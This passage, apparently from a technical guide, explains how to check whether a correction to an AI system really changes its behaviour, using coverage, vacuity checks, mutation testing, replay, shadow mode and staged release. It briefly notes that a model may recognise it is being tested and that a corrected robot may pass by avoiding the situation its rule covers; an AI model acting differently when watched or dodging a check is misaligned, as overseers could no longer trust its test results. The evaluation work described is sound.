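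Driving adds many conditions that vary independently, such as weather, light, road surface and the behaviour of other vehicles. Twenty conditions with 5 possible values each give 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Testing them all at one per second would take about 3 million years.

*Pairwise coverage* requires much less, only that every value of each condition occur at least once with every value of each other condition. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. Each test covers 190 of them, one per pair. At least 25 tests are necessary, because any two conditions have 25 combinations. A known construction covers all 4,750 with 45 tests.

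A smaller case shows what this leaves out. Suppose correction B has to work for adults and children, in bright and dim light, on dry and wet floors. These four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Person | Light | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult | Bright | Dry |
| 2 | Adult | Dim | Wet |
| 3 | Child | Bright | Wet |
| 4 | Child | Dim | Dry |

None of them has a child in dim light on a wet floor. If the robot fails only when all three conditions occur together, perhaps because it sees the child late and then skids, the failure goes unnoticed even though pairwise coverage is 100 per cent. With 20 conditions, the tests miss a larger share of the three-way combinations. Any three conditions with 5 values each have 125 combinations, and 45 tests can include at most 45 of them, so at least 64 per cent are missed.

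Pairwise coverage also depends on the list of conditions. If the list omits clothing, all 45 tests could show people in yellow vests, and they wouldn't reveal whether the robot had learned to stop only for yellow. Kim and colleagues describe training a second network to compress the inputs into a few features, then counting the combinations of those features that the tests contain. That network can find conditions that people overlooked, but only if they appear in the inputs it receives. Any list will include some impossible combinations, such as snow at 35 degrees. The checker should remove these before calculating coverage, and should include more than one test for each common combination.

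For language models, coverage is usually measured by topic or task, and broad labels can hide untested cases as much as wide ranges do. One example is the correction that makes an agent ask before deleting files. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 moments when the agent was about to delete something without approval. In 600 it typed a command, in 300 it used a file tool, and in 100 it ran a script it had written. The maker has 200 tests, and the agent uses the file tool in all of them. In a report by task, "deleting files" would count as covered. But the tests cover only one of the three methods, which accounts for 30 per cent of the real cases, and another 200 tests with the file tool would not raise either figure.

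### Rules that pass because nothing triggers them

Engineers who use formal verification say that a rule of the form "whenever P happens, Q follows" holds *vacuously* if P never happens. Passing a test this way is not evidence that the correction worked. For example, if the door stays shut and nobody crosses the robot's path in room 8, the rule "whenever a person crosses the robot's path in room 8, the robot stops" is true of the corrected robot, the old robot and a robot that never stops for anybody.

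Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of the rules for a new hardware design passed vacuously in the first verification runs, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule, or the description of the environment. This shows that specialists in writing rules often make this mistake, but the figure comes from hardware projects in the 1990s and doesn't predict the rate for AI systems.

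To detect a vacuous pass, a checker replaces a rule's conclusion with something impossible and runs the verification again. If "whenever a person crosses the robot's path in room 8, 1 equals 2" also passes, nobody ever crosses its path there. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation of a tool that verifies blockchain programs, describes an automatic version of this check that adds a false statement to the end of each rule. In its example, a rule first assumes that account zero has an empty balance. The program rejects every query about account zero, so no run gets past the assumption and the rule passes whatever the program does.

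Not every vacuous pass is a mistake. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity warnings meaningless. A rule about what the robot does in a fire will pass vacuously in any model of the building that has no fires, and the model's maker may have left fires out on purpose. The checker then knows that the fire rule needs a separate test.

The same check works on ordinary tests and only requires counting the tests in which the rule applied. Suppose the file-deleting agent passes 399 of 400 tests of the rule "if you are about to delete files without approval, ask". If it was about to delete files without approval in only 20 of those tests, it asked in 19 of those 20 and passed the other 380 because the rule never applied. Its success rate is therefore 95 per cent instead of 99.75, with a much wider margin of error.

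The checker should also count the triggers for the old version. If the old robot met people in room 3 in 200 simulated trips and the new one met them in none, the new robot may have learned to avoid the room. Its behaviour has changed, but it passes the test of the stopping rule only because the rule never applied, so the maker has not shown that the robot stops for anyone.

### What a coverage figure can support

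Passing the tests is weak evidence that a correction works if the tests cover few of the inputs it affects. If the old and corrected versions differ only when a person is in room 3, and no test puts a person there, the old version would have passed the same tests. If the tests reach only some groups of affected inputs, a pass supports a claim about those groups only, so the maker should report the number of tests for each group next to that group's share of real use.

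High coverage doesn't show that a correction has an effect. Tests with a person in room 3 run every changed line of correction C and reach the right state, but the robot still drives on. Ivanković (2014), on Google's testing blog, describes engineers who use coverage to find code that needs more tests but don't assume that covered code is well tested. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks, where a few tests of extreme cases may find many faults but cover very little. Mutation testing is an alternative to measuring coverage.

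Running the same tests on the old version, as in differential testing, is more informative than any coverage figure. If the old version also passes every test, the tests are no evidence that the correction works, even at 100 per cent coverage.

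## Check with mutation testing that the tests would notice

If the old and new versions of a system get the same results on every test, the correction may have no effect, or the tests may be unable to detect it. Mutation testing helps a checker tell which, by making small deliberate changes to the program and counting how many the tests detect. Testers call each altered copy a mutant. A test *kills* a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original.

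### What the mutation score measures

The *mutation score* is the share of killable mutants that the tests kill:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The formula leaves out equivalent mutants because they behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them.

Suppose correction B is the written rule "if the robot is in room 3 and a person is within 2 metres, stop". The maker has two tests, one with a person half a metre away in room 3 and one with nobody in the room. A checker makes four mutants of the rule.

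| Mutant | Person at half a metre | Nobody in the room | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Room 3" becomes "room 4" | Drives on instead of stopping | Same | Killed |
| The instruction to stop is missing | Drives on instead of stopping | Same | Killed |
| "2 metres" becomes "1 metre" | Same | Same | Survives |
| The rule takes the absolute value of the distance | Same | Same | Equivalent, because a distance is never negative |

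The score is two out of three, although the two tests cover every line and branch of the rule. A third test with a person at 1.5 metres would kill the surviving mutant.

*Using State Infection Conditions to Detect Equivalent Mutants*, by Just, Ernst and Fraser, reports a similar gap for a small program that classifies triangles. A tool wrote 14 tests that covered every branch. The tests reached all 125 mutants but killed only 92 of the 116 that were not equivalent, a score of 79 per cent. Adding 19 tests aimed at the survivors raised the score to 100 per cent.

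The same thing happens in large products. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes privacy faults into the company's code and then writes tests to catch them. Each of the 571 resulting tests caught a fault that all the existing tests had missed. Nearly half of them (277) covered no new lines of code, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them.

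### The correction as a mutant

A checker can treat the old version as the original and the corrected version as the mutant. If a test passes on one version and fails on the other, its input is a candidate witness. If no test does, either the correction behaves the same as the old version or the tests are too weak.

Only tests that use reachable inputs and judge what the robot does should count. A test that puts a simulated person in room 8 kills correction A, so A is not an equivalent mutant, but it is still empty because the robot never meets anyone there. A test that reads the robot's memory kills correction C, which is empty too. Testers call mutation testing *strong* when a kill requires a difference in what the program does. In *weak* mutation testing, a difference in the program's internal state is enough.

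When no test kills the correction, the checker can make mutants of the code around it. If the tests kill most of them, the tests are sensitive to what that code does, so the correction's survival is a sign that it is empty. If the mutants also survive, the tests may be too weak there, or the code may never run, as with A.

Tests can be much more sensitive to some parts of a change than to others. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined patches that AI coding agents had written for 271 programming tasks. The tasks' own tests killed 83.4 per cent of the mutants in code that those tests needed, but only 31.2 per cent in the rest of the patch. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since the study used the same tests to determine which code was needed, but a correction in the less sensitive part of a patch could easily do nothing without any test showing it. The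 study first ran every test on unmutated code, and counted a kill only if the mutant broke a test that had passed there.

### Planting corrections with a known effect

Mutants of nearby code give only a rough idea of how far to trust a result. A checker can measure this by introducing corrections whose effect is already known and counting how many the tests flag. The tests flag a correction when at least one of them gives a different result on the old and new versions.

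Suppose someone who did not write the robot's tests prepares 40 corrections. Twenty are effective, each with a confirmed witness that does not come from the tests, and the other 20 are empty. The tests flag 14 of the effective corrections and 1 of the empty ones. The flagged empty correction could be a rule about room 9, flagged because a test placed a simulated person there.

Now suppose that one real correction in five is empty. Out of 100 real corrections, the checker should expect these results:

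| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Empty | 1 | 19 | 20 |

The tests miss 6 of 20 effective corrections, or 30 per cent, and 30 per cent of 80 is 24. They leave 95 per cent of the empty ones unflagged, which is 19 of 20. Of the 43 unflagged corrections, 19 are empty:

P(empty | not flagged) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 0.19 / 0.43 ≈ 44%.

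A flagged correction has a 1 in 57 chance (about 2 per cent) of being empty, so a flag from these tests is good evidence of an effect. If the tests don't flag a correction, the chances that it is empty are almost even, and the checker should go back to searching for a witness.

Stronger tests would make the absence of a flag better evidence that a correction is empty. If they flagged 19 of the 20 effective corrections, an unflagged correction would have an 83 per cent chance of being empty. That chance also depends on the share of real corrections that are empty. The selective maker in an earlier example accepted 28 corrections, of which 20 were empty. With the original tests, an unflagged correction from that maker would have an 89 per cent chance of being empty. A checker can estimate the share of empty corrections from past corrections that somebody investigated thoroughly, but should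 try several values if few corrections have been investigated this way.

Twenty planted corrections of each kind is also a small sample. If the tests flag 14 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, which would put the 44 per cent figure anywhere from about 30 to 67 per cent.

### How to plant a correction that does nothing

The checker needs to plant a change that provably does nothing but still looks like a real correction, because a change that only seems harmless might have an effect that nobody thought of.

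For ordinary code, Just and colleagues' method provides a proof. To kill a mutant, a test must reach the changed place and make the program's state differ there. The method writes both requirements as conditions on the input and passes them to a constraint solver. For the mutant that takes the absolute value of a distance d, the conditions are

d ≥ 0 and |d| ≠ d.

No number satisfies both, so no test can kill the mutant. In the triangle program, one mutant replaces the check a = c with a ≤ c, at a point where a and b are already equal. A test with sides of 2, 2 and 3 kills this mutant, because the original moves on to its next check while the mutant classifies the triangle as equilateral.

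Just and colleagues used the solver on 17 mutants that the first 14 tests had reached without changing the state. It proved 8 of them equivalent. It found inputs for the other 9, and tests built from these inputs killed 8. The last mutant was also equivalent, because later code always cancelled the difference. The method can therefore miss an equivalent mutant. It also gives no answer when the solver cannot handle the code, for instance because of a loop. A proof has to cover every path to the changed place.

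The planted set should include more than one kind of empty correction. Some can copy A, with a rule for a room behind the shut door, to expose tests that use unreachable inputs. Others can copy C, with a new value that no movement rule reads, to expose tests that check the memory instead of the movement.

A neural network needs a different construction. In a network that uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the checker can pick a neuron, double its incoming weights and its constant, and halve its outgoing weights. Since ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x), the two changes cancel. The checker can do this to many neurons and alter a large share of the weights without changing any output. Rounding does not affect the result, because computers double and halve numbers exactly unless the numbers are extremely large or small.

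If the real correction involves retraining, the checker should also retrain the old version on the same data with a new random seed. The two networks will disagree on some inputs even though nobody intended a change, so tests that flag the retrained version are picking up chance differences.

### Mutants that no test can kill

Equivalent mutants lower the mutation score unless the tester excludes them. Suppose a tester makes 50 mutants, of which 5 are equivalent, and the tests kill 36. The true score is 36 out of 45, or 80 per cent, but a tester who overlooked the 5 would report 72 per cent and might spend days trying to write tests for mutants that no test can kill.

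Equivalent mutants are common. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite studies in which 4 to 39 per cent of mutants were equivalent. Foster and colleagues put the usual rate at 10 to 15 per cent for rule-based tools, and found a higher rate when a language model wrote the mutants. A quarter of the 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code. The researchers also checked 381 mutants by hand and found 36 per cent equivalent.

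No procedure can detect every equivalent mutant, but a compiler can detect some. It translates the original and the mutant into machine code and removes unnecessary steps. If the resulting machine code is identical, the two programs behave identically. This is worth trying on any correction to ordinary code, because it takes seconds and a match proves that the correction doesn't change the program's behaviour. Different machine code can still do the same thing, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the correction has an effect.

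Shu and colleagues compared compilers with language models on 3,302 pairs of Java methods and 1,088 pairs in C, each an original and its mutant. They used half of the pairs for training and half for testing. Their main measure, the F1 score, combines precision (what share of the pairs given a label should have it) with recall (what share of the pairs that should have a label get it). They averaged it over the two labels, "equivalent" and "not equivalent".

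| Method | F1, Java | F1, C |
|---|---|---|
| Best compiler comparison | 50.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 53.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4, with three examples | 55.9% | 24.4% |
| UniXCoder, a small code model, after further training | 86.6% | 88.5% |
| CodeT5+, another code model, after further training | 85.6% | 91.6% |

The figures for C are easy to misread because 83 per cent of the C pairs were equivalent. A detector that called every pair equivalent would score 45 per cent. GPT-4, when asked directly, called nearly every pair different and scored less than half that. The compilers' scores are low partly because the researchers counted every program that failed to compile as a wrong answer. The trained models had an advantage because the researchers split the pairs at random, so the models had probably seen other mutants of the same programs during training. They might do worse on an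 unfamiliar program. All the general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

Foster and colleagues asked a language model whether two versions of a class would always do the same thing. When they counted "unsure" as "equivalent", its precision was 0.79 and its recall 0.47, so it missed more than half of the equivalent mutants. Comments were a large part of the problem. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model told to insert a fault had only added a comment, such as one announcing a bug in how the program resets a user's custom reactions. The detector often relied on the comment and classified the mutant as not equivalent. After they removed added comments and discarded identical code, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96.

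These high figures may not hold for corrections. Foster and colleagues attribute them to the mutants, nearly all of which were obviously different from the original or obviously the same. Only 10 of the 381 made the human assessor stop and think. They also used the weak standard, under which a change of internal state makes a mutant non-equivalent, so their detector would be right to call correction C a real change. Given the effect of the misleading comments, a checker who asks a language model to review a correction should first remove the maker's description of what it does.

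### When retraining alone changes the system

Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave differently, so a single differing result does not show that a mutation had any effect. Researchers train several copies of both the original and the mutant, and count the mutant as killed only if the difference between the two groups is statistically significant.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, built a mutation tool for reinforcement learning based on real faults. They collected 2,787 posts about programming problems from GitHub and question-and-answer sites, and sorted the faults they found into types. From these they derived 15 mutation operators (rules for making mutants) and implemented 8. The operators change how a system learns, for example by cutting training short, making the system value future rewards less, or reducing how much it explores.

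They tried the operators on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, parking a car and controlling a humanoid robot. They trained 10 agents for each version and paired each original with a mutant that had the same seed. They then ran both agents in each pair from a set of starting situations and compared their successes and failures with Fisher's exact test. This test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two agents were equally good. If the original succeeds in 48 of 50 situations and the mutant in 40, the probability is about 3 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent limit and counts as a kill. With 47 and 42 successes, it is about 20 per cent, which does not count as a kill. The mutant counts as killed overall if at least half of the pairs show a kill.

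Thomas and colleagues also removed mutants that were likely equivalent to the original, because even the training situations could not kill them, and trivial mutants, which failed in more than 90 per cent of the training situations that the original handled. The same filter is useful for planted corrections, because without it, tests that detect only very large effects would look good.

They then compared an easy set of tests with a hard one. The easy set contained the situations in which the original agent was most comfortably in control. The hard set contained situations in which a second network predicted that the mutant was likely to fail.

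| Task | Learning algorithm | Score of easy tests | Score of hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Pole | PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Spacecraft | DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Spacecraft | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Parking | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking | TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid | TQC | 5% | 10% |

On every task except the pole, a maker using the easy tests would have missed most of the mutants. The hard set had 100 situations to the easy set's 50, and the researchers fitted it to the mutants. Even with these advantages, it detected few of the humanoid mutants, so a correction to a complicated robot could well change what the robot does without the tests flagging it.

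Thomas and colleagues were looking for faults, so they discarded every pair in which the mutant did better than the original. A checker who borrows this method should count differences in both directions, because a correction is supposed to make the system better.

### How the definition of a kill changes the verdict

Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, compared three definitions of a kill on the same mutants. Their tool, RLMutation, has 11 operators. Some corrupt what the agent observes, for instance by adding noise to its rewards. Others imitate programming mistakes, such as never updating the agent's view of its state, or change the design of its network. They trained 20 agents for each version on the pole and spacecraft tasks, and used these definitions:

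- **Ratio.** The mutant earns less than 90 per cent of the original's average reward in at least 80 per cent of the pairs.
- **Reward test.** A statistical test finds a large enough difference between the rewards of the 20 originals and those of the 20 mutants.
- **Distance test.** The rewards of originals and mutants differ more from each other than the rewards of two groups of originals do.

The table shows how many of 12 mutants each definition killed for two of the three learning algorithms.

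| Task and algorithm | Ratio | Reward test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, PPO | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Pole, A2C | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Spacecraft, PPO | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Spacecraft, A2C | 6 | 7 | 9 |

For the pole task with A2C, the same agents and tests give a score of 58 or 100 per cent, depending on the definition. A maker who chose the definition afterwards could present the same correction as either effective or harmless, so the acceptance criterion should fix the definition in advance.

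Some kills may be false alarms, so a definition that produces more kills is not necessarily better. The distance test has the advantage of a built-in noise baseline, but it repeatedly draws overlapping groups of 10 from the same 20 agents, so its results can look more certain than 20 agents justify. The checker can find any definition's false-alarm rate by applying it to two fresh batches of the old version.

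Tambon and colleagues also changed the test environments. They varied the mass of the cart and pole, and the gravity and engine power in the spacecraft task, and searched for the most extreme settings at which healthy agents still earned about the usual rewards. In these environments, the tests detected several mutants that they had missed in the normal one. On the pole task with PPO, they detected three such mutants in three of the four environments each. They detected one spacecraft mutant, which used a different activation function, in four of eight environments, all with weaker gravity than normal.

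Modifying the environment can make tests more sensitive without retraining anything, but it can also mislead whoever is checking. If the spacecraft will only ever land under normal gravity, a difference that appears under weaker gravity is not evidence that the correction changes real landings, however clear the statistics are. For the delivery robot, a wet floor or a dim corridor would be a fair modification if the building sometimes has them.

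### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent often consists of several models with different instructions, tools and permissions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, mutated these arrangements in ten systems with 49 agents in total. In one system, for an airline's customer service, one agent answers general questions and another changes seat bookings. A mutation might cut the link between two agents, make a tool return errors, delete an agent's instructions, or let the question-answering agent change bookings.

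They made 1,084 mutants, ran each relevant test three times, and counted a mutant as killed if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. They used several criteria to judge the difference, including which tools and agents the system used and whether the mutant made a tool call that the original forbids.

| Tests | Killed by change in tools and agents used | Killed by forbidden call |
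|---|---|---|
| Quick checks like a developer's | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| Checks of whether each agent does its task | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Random 10 per cent of all checks | 48.8% | 40.1% |

The percentages are shares of the mutants that a full set of checks could kill. The full set therefore scores 100 per cent by definition, but this doesn't show that it would find every fault.

The tests detected lost abilities much more reliably than lost restrictions. The developer-style checks caught 97 per cent of the mutations that took away a tool the agent needed, but 28 per cent of those that deleted a restriction. The other two sets of tests caught about 20 per cent of the deleted restrictions. Few ordinary requests lead an agent to try something forbidden, so few tests exercise the restriction. Many safety corrections add a restriction, and tests that cannot detect a rule's removal cannot show that adding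 it had any effect, because both comparisons are between the same two versions. The maker needs tests that give the agent a reason to make the forbidden call.

Whether a change counts as empty depends on which outcomes matter. In these systems, an agent still could not use a tool after the restriction on it was deleted, because the mutation did not add the tool to the agent's permissions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh found that 100 of the 126 such mutants changed the course or result of a run, but none led to a forbidden call, so all 126 are empty if forbidden calls are the only outcome that matters.

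With only three runs per test, a test can appear to notice a change by chance. If the unchanged system departs from its usual behaviour in one run in ten, the chance that it does so in at least two of three runs is 2.8 per cent for one test. With ten tests, the chance that this happens in at least one of them is about 25 per cent. To find out how often it happens, a checker should plant some changes that do nothing.

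*AgentAssay* (2026) mutates an agent's prompt, tools, model or context, and distinguishes changes that should matter, such as dropping an instruction, from changes that should not, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Synonym swaps can serve as controls, but they are weaker than changes proven to have no effect, because a language model may respond differently to the new word.

### Whether planted changes resemble real corrections

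The calculation with 14 and 1 out of 20 assumes that the tests detect real corrections about as often as planted changes. The most serious objection to the method is that real corrections may be harder or easier to detect, since someone invented the planted changes.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) summarises three earlier studies that link mutation testing to the detection of real faults in ordinary software. Just and co-workers found in 2014 that tests with higher mutation scores also detected more real faults in Java projects. Petrović and co-workers reported in 2021 that tests written to kill mutants caught real bugs at Google. Laurent and co-workers confirmed the link in 2022 on a larger collection of faults.

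For neural networks, Ahmed and colleagues made the comparison themselves, with 86 real faults from four public collections. They trained each faulty, repaired and mutated version five times. For every test input, they calculated the share of runs in which the repaired network was right and the other one wrong. Write m for this share when the other network is the mutant and f when it is the faulty one. Their measure of *coupling* is

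coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m,

with both sums over all the test inputs. Suppose three inputs expose a mutant in 100, 60 and 20 per cent of runs, and a real fault in 80, 60 and 0 per cent. The coupling is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.2), or about 78 per cent, so inputs that expose the mutant are mostly good at exposing the fault.

Ahmed and colleagues found that mutants made before training, by changing the data or the training program, had significantly stronger coupling to the real faults than mutants made by editing the weights of a trained network. To find out whether tests would detect a retrained correction, a checker should therefore plant changes in the data or the training program. This is much slower, taking about 150 times as long as editing weights in one study they cite. The finding shows only that these mutants are more realistic than the other kind, and they may still not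 be realistic enough.

Other evidence is less reassuring. Both reinforcement-learning tools based their operators at least partly on real faults, but Thomas and colleagues found that RLMutation's mutants were so easy to kill that the easy and hard tests scored almost the same on them. Mutants based on real faults can evidently still be too easy to detect. At Meta, the faults were meant to concern privacy, but engineers judged only 36 per cent of the resulting tests to be definitely or possibly related to privacy.

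Language models can also write mutants that no programmer would. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a model had to write mutants that broke one specific requirement. Unless told to change the program's logic, it copied values from the test meant to catch the mutant. One mutant failed only if the settings contained the same two port numbers as that test. Almost no reasonable test could detect a change that depends on two arbitrary numbers, so a checker who planted such corrections would underestimate the tests. Even with the tests of three AI models combined, 41 per cent of the benchmark's 12,130 mutants survived.

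None of these studies covered corrections. The closest substitute is probably the system's own history. The checker can undo earlier corrections that are known to have worked, one at a time, and see whether the tests detect the difference. These corrections are real changes by the same developers, but they are a biased sample because people are more likely to know that a correction worked if its effect was large.

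To allow for this, the checker should include some planted corrections whose effect is no larger than the smallest one that counts under the acceptance criterion. Suppose a test set contains 20 independent crossings in room 3. If a planted correction changes what the robot does at half of all crossings, the set will almost certainly include one where the versions differ. If the real correction changes what it does at only 5 per cent, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

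## Measure the change on real inputs and in use

Tests built in advance depend on which situations their designers chose. Recorded and live inputs come from actual use, so a checker can use them to measure how often a correction changes what the system does. The checker usually starts by replaying recorded inputs through both versions, then runs the new version alongside the old one on live inputs without using its outputs, and then lets the new version act for a small share of users.

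### Replaying recorded inputs

For the delivery robot, the checker feeds both versions the sensor readings from last year's 5,000 trips and compares the movements they output. If the door stayed shut all year, correction A changes none of the movements. Correction B changes the robot's movement at the 200 or so moments when somebody crossed its path in room 3.

Replay takes little effort and puts nobody at risk, and every difference it finds is on an input that has occurred. But once the new version acts differently, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the robot would encounter. Suppose a visitor stepped in front of the robot 12 seconds into a trip, the old version drove on, and the visitor jumped aside. At 20 seconds the recording shows the doorway to room 4, but the new version would have stopped at 12 seconds and might still be in room 3.

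The checker can still use each later reading on its own. The old version did reach that doorway, so if the new version would act differently there, the doorway is a real situation in which the correction changes what the system does. But the checker can't combine the new version's choices to count collisions or measure journey times, because the new version would never have made that trip. To study the outcome, the checker has to cut the recording at the first difference and continue in a simulator, which requires a guess about how the visitor reacts.

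Conversations have the same problem. If the old file-handling agent deleted some files, the user's next message may ask where they went. A new version that asked for permission first would never have received that message.

Weighting can sometimes make the rest of a recording usable. If the old policy π acted partly at random, some trips contain the actions that the new policy π′ prefers. The checker multiplies the ratios π′(a|s)/π(a|s) for all the actions in a trip and weights the trip's outcome by the result. Suppose the old robot stopped at one crossing in ten and the new one stops at nine in ten. On a trip with five crossings, the new robot would stop at all five 59 per cent of the time. The old robot did so on one such trip in 100,000, and that trip gets a weight of 9⁵, or 59,049. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of trips, and the recordings may contain none. The robot in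 the main example never stopped for anyone, so weighting its logs cannot reveal what happens when it does.

### Running the new version silently

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new version receives live inputs and chooses actions, but only the old version's actions take effect. This tests the new version on current conditions instead of last year's, and nobody could have fitted the correction to these inputs, because they didn't exist when it was made. The new version also has to work at real speed. If it needs half a second to recognise a person, it may stop too late in the building, even though the replay set no time limit. A language model also gets fewer clues that somebody is testing it, because the requests are real.

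People still react only to the old version, so silent running, like replay, can't show how they would react to the new one. A silent agent that uses tools can search files freely, but it mustn't send an email or delete anything. The checker has to stop it before it does so or give it a copy of the files to work on.

### Releasing it in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first, perhaps 1 per cent, then to 5, 25 and 100 per cent, and goes back to the old version if something goes wrong. Of the three steps, only this one can show how people respond to the new behaviour and what happens afterwards.

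The maker should choose at random which robots or users get the new version, and run both versions over the same period. If the corrected robots all start on a quiet floor or in a quiet month, they will have fewer near misses whether or not the correction works. For a chatbot, it's better to randomize by user than by message, so that no conversation mixes the two versions.

A staged release can take a long time to show a fall in harm. To compare two rates that differ by δ and average p, each group needs about

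16 × p(1 − p)/δ²

cases. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. Suppose a correction reduces near misses from 2 to 1 per cent of crossings. Each version then needs about 2,400 crossings, and one robot with 200 crossings a year would take 12 years to collect them. The change in behaviour itself is much easier to see. If the old robot never stops and the new one stops at nine crossings in ten, a dozen crossings are enough. The checker should therefore measure the behaviour named in the acceptance criterion directly, and use other evidence for how much harm it prevents.

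Small stages can also miss changes in people's behavior that appear only at larger scale. If one robot in fifty stops for people, nobody will rely on it to stop. Once all the robots stop, staff may begin to step out without looking, and a robot that fails to stop at one crossing in ten could be more dangerous than one that everybody avoids.

### Telling a change from noise

The checker first needs a noise baseline, which is how often the old agent acts differently when given the same request twice. Suppose it does so on 3 per cent of 1,000 requests. If the old and new agents then differ on 3.4 per cent, the extra 0.4 points are well within what chance produces in a sample of this size. Even a language model that always picks the most likely next token can vary between runs, because the computer may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once.

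A *two-sample test* measures how surprising the difference between two sets of outputs would be if both came from the same source. Suppose the checker sends one request to each version of the file-handling agent 10 times. The old version never asks before deleting, and the new one asks 6 times. If the versions were identical, those 6 could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs. The chance that they would all land in the same group is

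2 × C(10, 6) / C(20, 6) = 420 / 38,760 ≈ 1.1%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. If the new version had asked only 3 times, the figure would be 21 per cent, and the checker would need more runs.

For free text, the test needs a way to score how similar two answers are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

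MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two answers from one model, y and y′ are two from the other, k is the similarity score, and E is the average over many pairs. If both models produce the same mixture of answers, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. For example, k could be 1 when the agent does the same thing in two runs and 0 otherwise. If the old version asks 10 per cent of the time and the new one 30 per cent, the averages are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.66, so MMD² is 0.08. To see whether this difference could be due to chance, the checker shuffles the answers between the two groups many times, keeping each prompt's answers together, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the original ones.

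Gao and colleagues compared answers character by character. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, their test had a median probability of 77.4 per cent of detecting changes such as compressed weights and further training. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave different outputs from the weights Meta had released.

A maker can test the corrected model thoroughly and then keep serving the old one by mistake. An outsider who has the tested version can check for this by comparing its answers with those the public receives.

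A two-sample test detects any kind of difference, so a correction that only made answers shorter would produce a positive result. With enough samples, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A negative result may mean only that the sample was too small.

### How much a run without differences rules out

Suppose the two versions differ on a share p of trips, and a checker compares them on n independent trips. The chance of seeing no difference is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

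n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. If a checker sees no difference in n trips, the true rate of differences could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were higher, fewer than 5 per cent of samples of that size would show no difference.

If the robot makes 3,000 trips without a difference, the rate of differences could still be as high as one in 1,000, or five trips a year. Rearranged, the formula gives 3/p as the number of trips needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event of probability p at least once. For an event that happens on one trip in 10,000, such as the meeting behind the open door, that is about 30,000 trips, which would take one robot six years.

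The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the checker sees one difference and 6.3/n if the checker sees two. The checker must also count the right thing, which may not be trips. If people cross the robot's path in room 3 on one trip in 25, then 3,000 trips contain only 120 crossings, and a robot that behaved well at all of them could still fail at 2.5 per cent of crossings.

Now take an online service that answers 100 million queries a day.

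| Queries compared, with no difference | Rate still possible | Differences a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The service receives 30,000 queries in about 26 seconds, so inputs are plentiful, but judging the answers is difficult. If another AI model compares them and wrongly reports a difference for one in 10,000 identical pairs, it will raise 30,000 false alarms in the 300 million comparisons of the last row. Finding a few real differences among these would be hard.

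The rule also assumes that the trips or queries are independent. If a robot passes the same ten people every day, the checker learns much less from 3,000 trips than from 3,000 different encounters. If the door is either open all day or shut all day, the number of days is a better value for n.

### Events too rare to wait for

*Importance sampling* makes a rare event common in a simulator and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the staff leave the door open on 1 per cent of trips, and on 1 per cent of those the robot meets someone behind it. The checker simulates 2,000 trips with the door open on half of them, and sees about 10 meetings. Open doors are 50 times as common in the simulator as in the building, so each meeting counts as only 1/50 of a meeting. The estimate is

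10 × (1/50) / 2,000 = 1 in 10,000.

Without the change, the checker would need 100,000 trips to see 10 meetings. But the estimate is accurate only if the figure for the door is accurate. If the staff leave it open on 3 per cent of trips, the true rate is three times the estimate. The method also misses anything the altered simulator never produces.

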